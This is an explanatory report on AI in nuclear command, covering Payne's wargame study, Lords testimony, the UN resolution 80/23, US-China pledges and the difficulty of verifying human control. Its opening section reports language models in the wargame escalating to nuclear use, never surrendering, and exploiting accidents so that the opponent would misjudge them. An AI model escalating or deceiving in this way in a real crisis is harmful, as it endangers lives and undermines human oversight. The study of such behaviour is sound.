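In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) tested how AI models behave in a crisis. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

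On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention, and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one to simulate an accident, and told only the side that had the accident.

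At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which included threats and alerts, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use 17 per cent of the time in open-ended games, but in every game with a deadline. It won none of its four open-ended games against other models and six of its eight with a deadline. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less severe choice. In one case it had ordered strikes it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, which it did once.

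Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and the opponent could not tell them from deliberate moves. In some games, the model that had the accident then tried to exploit it, reasoning that its opponent would now think it more reckless than it was, so an accident in the strict sense created an opportunity for inadvertent escalation.

The rates are weak evidence of how often real leaders, or real advisory software, would choose nuclear weapons. The scoring partly explains the high rates of nuclear use, because the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne suggests that the models may not share the human taboo against nuclear weapons, but no people played the same game for comparison. Payne cites a separate 2024 experiment, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which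 language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

The study also did not test shorter decision time. Its deadlines limited the number of turns in a game, not the minutes the models had to think. GPT-5.2 was reacting to the prospect of final defeat, which is closer to a leader's fear that a chance is about to disappear than to a lack of time to decide. Payne adds that the deadlines belonged to particular storylines, so the content of those stories may explain some of the change. The study covered only 21 games, and newer versions have since replaced the models, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact percentages.

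Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and the findings apply more to models that advise people. A model that seems cautious without a deadline may recommend something far more dangerous when the same situation has one, so anyone evaluating it for crisis use would have to test it under both conditions. The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, but Payne could not directly observe whether that reasoning caused their choices, and an officer reading a model's explanation would have the same difficulty.

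### Race pressure and "slow AI"

Afina proposed slowing AI development to prevent premature use. The day before the Lords hearing, news broke of an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI models. Afina welcomed the letter's aims but thought six months far too short, since specialists had worked on the same problems for years without solving them. Afina therefore argued for "slow AI", which would leave time for thorough testing, building in legal and ethical standards, and a wider public discussion.

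The chair, Lord Lisvane, objected that the companies putting huge resources into AI had no interest in slowing down, and asked, "Slow AI is pie in the sky, is it not?" Afina conceded that slowing down might not suit them commercially, but replied that companies also have to think about their reputation and about criminal liability if they skip proper checks. Lisvane thought these concerns would persuade companies only if they affected profits, and he did not see a connection. Afina answered that regulation could create one.

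This reply is weaker for nuclear command than for commercial products, because the customer is a government, the system is secret and an injured party may never reach a court. Boulanin of SIPRI offered a better reason for hope, that armed forces are already slow to adopt technology because they have to review new weapons for legality and take the risk of failure seriously. Horowitz makes a similar point about nuclear forces, whose commanders want systems that work and do not want to give up control of them.

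Competition could weaken that caution. Afina said an AI arms race was not inevitable, but was "quite sceptical" that states could restrain themselves. She expected others to copy the experimental systems that companies had reportedly supplied to Ukraine. Boulanin preferred to speak of a race for capabilities, meaning data, skilled people and computer chips, but also feared that some states would field unsafe systems to keep up.

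In Horowitz's analysis, accidents become less likely if AI improves quickly, because it becomes more reliable, and also if it improves slowly, because armed forces will not think it ready. The greatest danger is that they are enthusiastic enough to put a system into service before anyone has fixed its faults. This suggests that slowing deployment in nuclear systems matters most, whatever the pace of research.

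Afina pointed the Lords to the US Food and Drug Administration as a model. Chatham House was studying how the agency releases products in phases and keeps checking them for side effects, so that it can withdraw one that goes wrong. A warning centre could apply the same idea by running new software alongside the old for several years before officers relied on it.

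## Human control over nuclear launch and the systems that inform it

Slower deployment leaves more time for testing, but it does not determine which tasks people should still do themselves once the software is in service. At the March 2023 hearing of the House of Lords committee, Lord Houghton, a former head of the British armed forces, asked for practical ways to keep humans involved without losing the benefits of AI.

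Afina said that the right degree of human control depends on the context. In a crowded city, where a mistake could kill many civilians, the law may require close human involvement. Where events move too fast for people to keep up, their slow reactions could lead to a breach of the law. Afina was sure that a person would always be accountable, so the harder question was where the benefits of using AI outweighed the risks. Armed forces should ask this at the design stage, starting with whether to give the task to AI at all. If they do use AI, they should choose settings and screens that suit the eventual users, who may know little about computing and may have had no part in testing.

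Afina was talking about military AI in general. Apart from the remark about speed, Afina's comments on nuclear weapons at the hearing were about secrecy and treaties. ChatGPT had just gained plug-ins that could connect it to online databases, and Afina warned that someone might use them to search the leaked flashcards for the locations of American nuclear weapons in Europe. Afina also suggested combining binding law with softer instruments, because the nuclear test-ban treaty had been so contentious. Governments have since taken roughly this approach to AI in nuclear command.

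### How much of this applies to nuclear weapons

The point about context applies well here, because few people would want the same rules for a program that schedules missile maintenance and one used to warn a president that an attack has begun.

Human slowness is a more difficult case. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to speed up its response with AI (*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, SIPRI). But faster software would probably not have revealed whether the warhead was nuclear. Pakistan would have found out by waiting for the impact,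 and a state can wait if it is confident that its forces would survive.

Accountability is less useful in nuclear command than on the battlefield. Houghton argued that a minister who approves a well-tested autonomous system remains accountable for what it does. Charles Ovink of the UN agreed, but asked how far it would be fair to hold the minister responsible for behaviour they had no reason to expect. A president who launched missiles because of a false warning would also be accountable, but punishing the president would not undo the launch.

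Afina's emphasis on design applies best here, because confusing screens should be identified before a crisis. It also raises the question of who makes the design decisions. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Herbert Lin (2025) of Stanford University warns that AI is more likely to enter nuclear forces through individual programmes than through high-level policy. He thinks policymakers should manage much of this process. If they do not, a programme manager who wants a faster display may decide what a president sees in a crisis, without anyone treating that decision as a matter of nuclear policy.

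### The frozen screen and the route planner

Afina gave two examples of how an interface could help people keep control. The first, from a company that makes targeting software, is a pop-up that freezes all decision-making until an operator judges whether the target is lawful. If the operator is distracted, the system stays paused instead of attacking.

A nuclear warning centre could use a similar screen. When a program reported a launch, the screen could hold the report until an officer confirmed that satellites and radar both showed it. But real missiles would keep flying during the delay. The officer would also need to check with people outside the system. Lin gives the example of a warning system that treats a test tape as real data, as happened in the United States in 1979. Nothing inside the system would reveal that mistake. Officers who have clicked "yes" in hundreds of drills may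 also do it again without thinking.

A freeze on the launch order itself would be riskier. It could stop a mistaken launch, but an intruder who learned how to trigger it might block a genuine order. Commanders who feared this might demand a way around the freeze, which would weaken the protection.

Afina's other example was a phone map app, which combines data on traffic, bus times and Tube strikes to propose a route. The user can change the settings to get a different one. Afina suggested that military users could adjust their software in the same way and filter out data they did not need at first.

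An officer in a warning centre could remove one satellite's data and see whether the program still reported an attack. If the warning disappeared, the officer would know that it depended on that one satellite. A program that allowed this test would be much better than one that gave only a verdict. Filtering is more dangerous because it may hide the data that would expose a mistake. A simplified screen might have left out the number of missiles, which made Petrov doubt the 1983 alarm.

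Afina also wanted armed forces to keep auditing systems after deployment, because software that changes after passing its legal review may stop complying with the law. Afina left open whether outsiders should do the audits, given military and industrial secrecy, but did not want people to "mark their own homework". Nuclear forces could at least use auditors from another part of government. Su and colleagues suggest that independent reviews of nuclear safeguards, such as the one the United States conducted in 2022, should look for failures in AI models.

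### Is control of the launch decision enough?

Few participants in this debate want a machine to make the final decision to launch. Participants disagree about whether reserving that decision for a person is enough, or whether states must also limit the AI that detects attacks, analyses information and recommends a response.

Christopher King, then head of the weapons of mass destruction branch at the UN disarmament office, told the House of Lords committee in June 2023 that decision-makers also need accurate information and as much time as possible. Lin similarly asks what it means for a president to be "in the loop" if everything the president knows comes from screens driven by GPT.

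Uses of AI in nuclear forces range from the plainly harmless, such as a spell-checker for emails at US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, to the plainly unacceptable, such as giving ChatGPT the launch codes. Between these extremes, Lin thinks that many uses are harmless or increase human control, a few could be catastrophic, and nobody knows enough to judge the others. Lin therefore asks six questions about each function of nuclear command. Each "yes" means that using AI for that function is less risky.

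| Question | Managing forces day to day | Monitoring threats | Planning | Deciding on use | Sending orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the stakes relatively low? | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Do businesses use AI for similar work? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but | Yes |
| Does a person have time to review the output? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Can anyone check the output against facts? | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | No | Yes |
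| Can operators separate the AI from the rest of the system? | Yes | Depends | Sometimes | No | No |
| Can anyone limit the worst effects of failure? | Yes | Depends | Yes | No | No |

Lin calls this a "strawman" meant to start a discussion, and two of the answers look too optimistic. People have time to review most intelligence reports, but a missile warning allows only minutes. Planning happens in peacetime, but it affects decisions in a crisis, when a president chooses among options that planners prepared earlier. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warned in July 2026 that the speed of AI could weaken human oversight of both these plans and the decisions themselves. He quoted the head of Strategic Command, who had said in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission.

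American policy already covers more than the launch order. Since 2022 the United States has promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues find that no state has fully explained which actions this includes. Lin adds that the promise does not guarantee enough human judgement, because a person can take part in every step and still approve whatever the software suggests.

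States also organise nuclear command differently. In India, only a political council can authorise nuclear use, while an executive council supplies the information for its decision. A promise about the launch decision would bind the political council but leave India free to use AI in preparing the executive council's advice. China and the United States also define NC3 differently, so they could sign the same text but make different commitments. Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers mainly to the software of command systems, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and managing forces.

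Even a perfectly kept promise of human control over nuclear command would not remove every danger. Lockheed Martin is adding AI to the US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles. In 2008 the Navy used an Aegis ship's missile against a satellite after changing the software. Lin worries that a Chinese warning satellite could detect an AI-driven Aegis launch and that China could mistake it for an attack on its satellites. No state has promised human control over anti-satellite weapons.

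The case for limiting AI beyond the launch decision is therefore strong, but it does not justify banning AI from every part of nuclear command. Lin's approach of judging each function separately fits the evidence better, although it requires governments to draw distinctions they have so far avoided.

### From the House of Lords to the United Nations

In December 2023 the Lords committee urged the government, in its report *Proceed with Caution*, to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications, because of the faults of current AI and the risk of escalation. Taken literally, such a ban would rule out even software that predicts when a communications link needs repair.

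In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the UK Government repeated its promise to maintain "human political control" of British nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". It said it was encouraging other nuclear states to promise the same, but did not take up the proposed ban. The promise protects political authority over the weapons but allows AI to shape the information that ministers receive. When a member of the Lords asked about AI in nuclear command a year later, the Ministry of Defence said only that research into the risks was under way.

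The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025. The resolution demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, and urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming this. It also calls for a common understanding of the issue and for measures to build confidence between states, and puts the subject on the 2026 agenda of the Assembly's disarmament committee. The preamble warns that AI could distort the information behind decisions and shorten the time for a response. The resolution does not ban AI and is not legally binding.

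The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, report that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour:

- **France, the United Kingdom and the United States** voted against because the text did not mention the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command.
- **Russia** voted against because it thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first.
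- **Israel and North Korea** also voted against.
- **China** abstained, for reasons similar to those of the other nuclear powers.
- **Pakistan** abstained because the text ignored risks outside nuclear command, and differences in how states run their systems and what they disclose about them.
- **India** also abstained.

Britain voted against a resolution on human control less than two years after promising its parliament human control. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the resolution covers whole command systems and the promise covers political control of the weapons. But the stated objection is weak, since a government can believe that AI will improve early warning and still agree that people should oversee it. Pakistan had a better argument, as Lin's Aegis example shows.

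Some officials from states without nuclear weapons object to these promises for a different reason, saying in private meetings that stressing human control may make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Su and colleagues report that such doubts led the United States to drop a sentence on human control from its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support. By 2025, most non-nuclear states were willing to vote for the principle at the UN.

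The resolution asks for published policies but leaves each government to write its own. UNIDIR's *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*, published in October 2026, advise states on the technical, legal and political questions AI raises in security and defence. UNIDIR began the work because most national AI policies ignored defence or barely mentioned it. The guidelines cover defence in general, but a nuclear-armed state could use its strategy to list the tasks in nuclear command that it will not give to AI.

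### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully, but did not define human control or say which systems it covered.

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

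Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the 2024 agreement, but it requires less of the people making them. An officer who glances at a recommendation and approves it is involved in the decision but may not control it. The Chinese phrase is stronger but applies to AI in general. Without a shared text, neither government can show that the other has broken the agreement. The 2024 statement remains the clearer commitment on nuclear weapons.

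### Why pledges are hard to verify

Inspectors can monitor nuclear material because it is physical, but software is much harder to monitor. James Johnson, a nuclear specialist at the University of Aberdeen, told the Lords committee that an inspector may see a vehicle's sensors but not its algorithm, and that a smart weapon may look just like a dumb one. To check a nuclear command centre, inspectors would need to read the code, and no state is likely to show a rival the software that handles its launch orders. Even if a state did, it could install a different version after the inspectors left.

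A promise of human control is harder to check than a ban on a particular program. Inspectors might confirm that an officer must press a key before a warning goes further, but they could not tell whether that officer would question the machine's output in a crisis. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as AI, and Lin notes that Russian and Western views differ greatly.

Critics therefore doubt that pledges achieve much. Saltini and a co-author, quoted by Su and colleagues, say that without benchmarks and rules to support them, pledges are "little more than an illusion of safety". King thought even an unverifiable agreement could reduce risk and build confidence if every nuclear state joined it, especially if it also banned interference with command systems. A pledge may also help inside a government, because officials can cite it to oppose a program that would break it.

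A domestic law would be stronger, since courts and legislators could enforce it without foreign inspectors. In 2023 members of the US Congress introduced a bill to bar the use of federal money to launch nuclear weapons with an autonomous system that lacks meaningful human control. Johnson told the Lords that opponents thought the bill would weaken deterrence, leave the president less time, and give up a bargaining chip, so that Russia and China would have less reason to negotiate. The 2024 agreement is some evidence against the last argument, because Xi accepted the principle two years after the United States had adopted it.

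Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons as an achievable first step, since no state is thought to have any in service. The ban might have to cover every autonomous craft able to carry a nuclear weapon, because a state could otherwise claim that its craft were conventional.

Lin proposes that states reduce the pressure to rely on AI indirectly, by banning anti-satellite weapons, weapons that strike the ground from space, and submarine missiles that fly on low, fast paths. These bans would give leaders more time to decide. They would be difficult to negotiate, but rivals could detect many forbidden tests with their own satellites and radars, without inspecting anyone's software.
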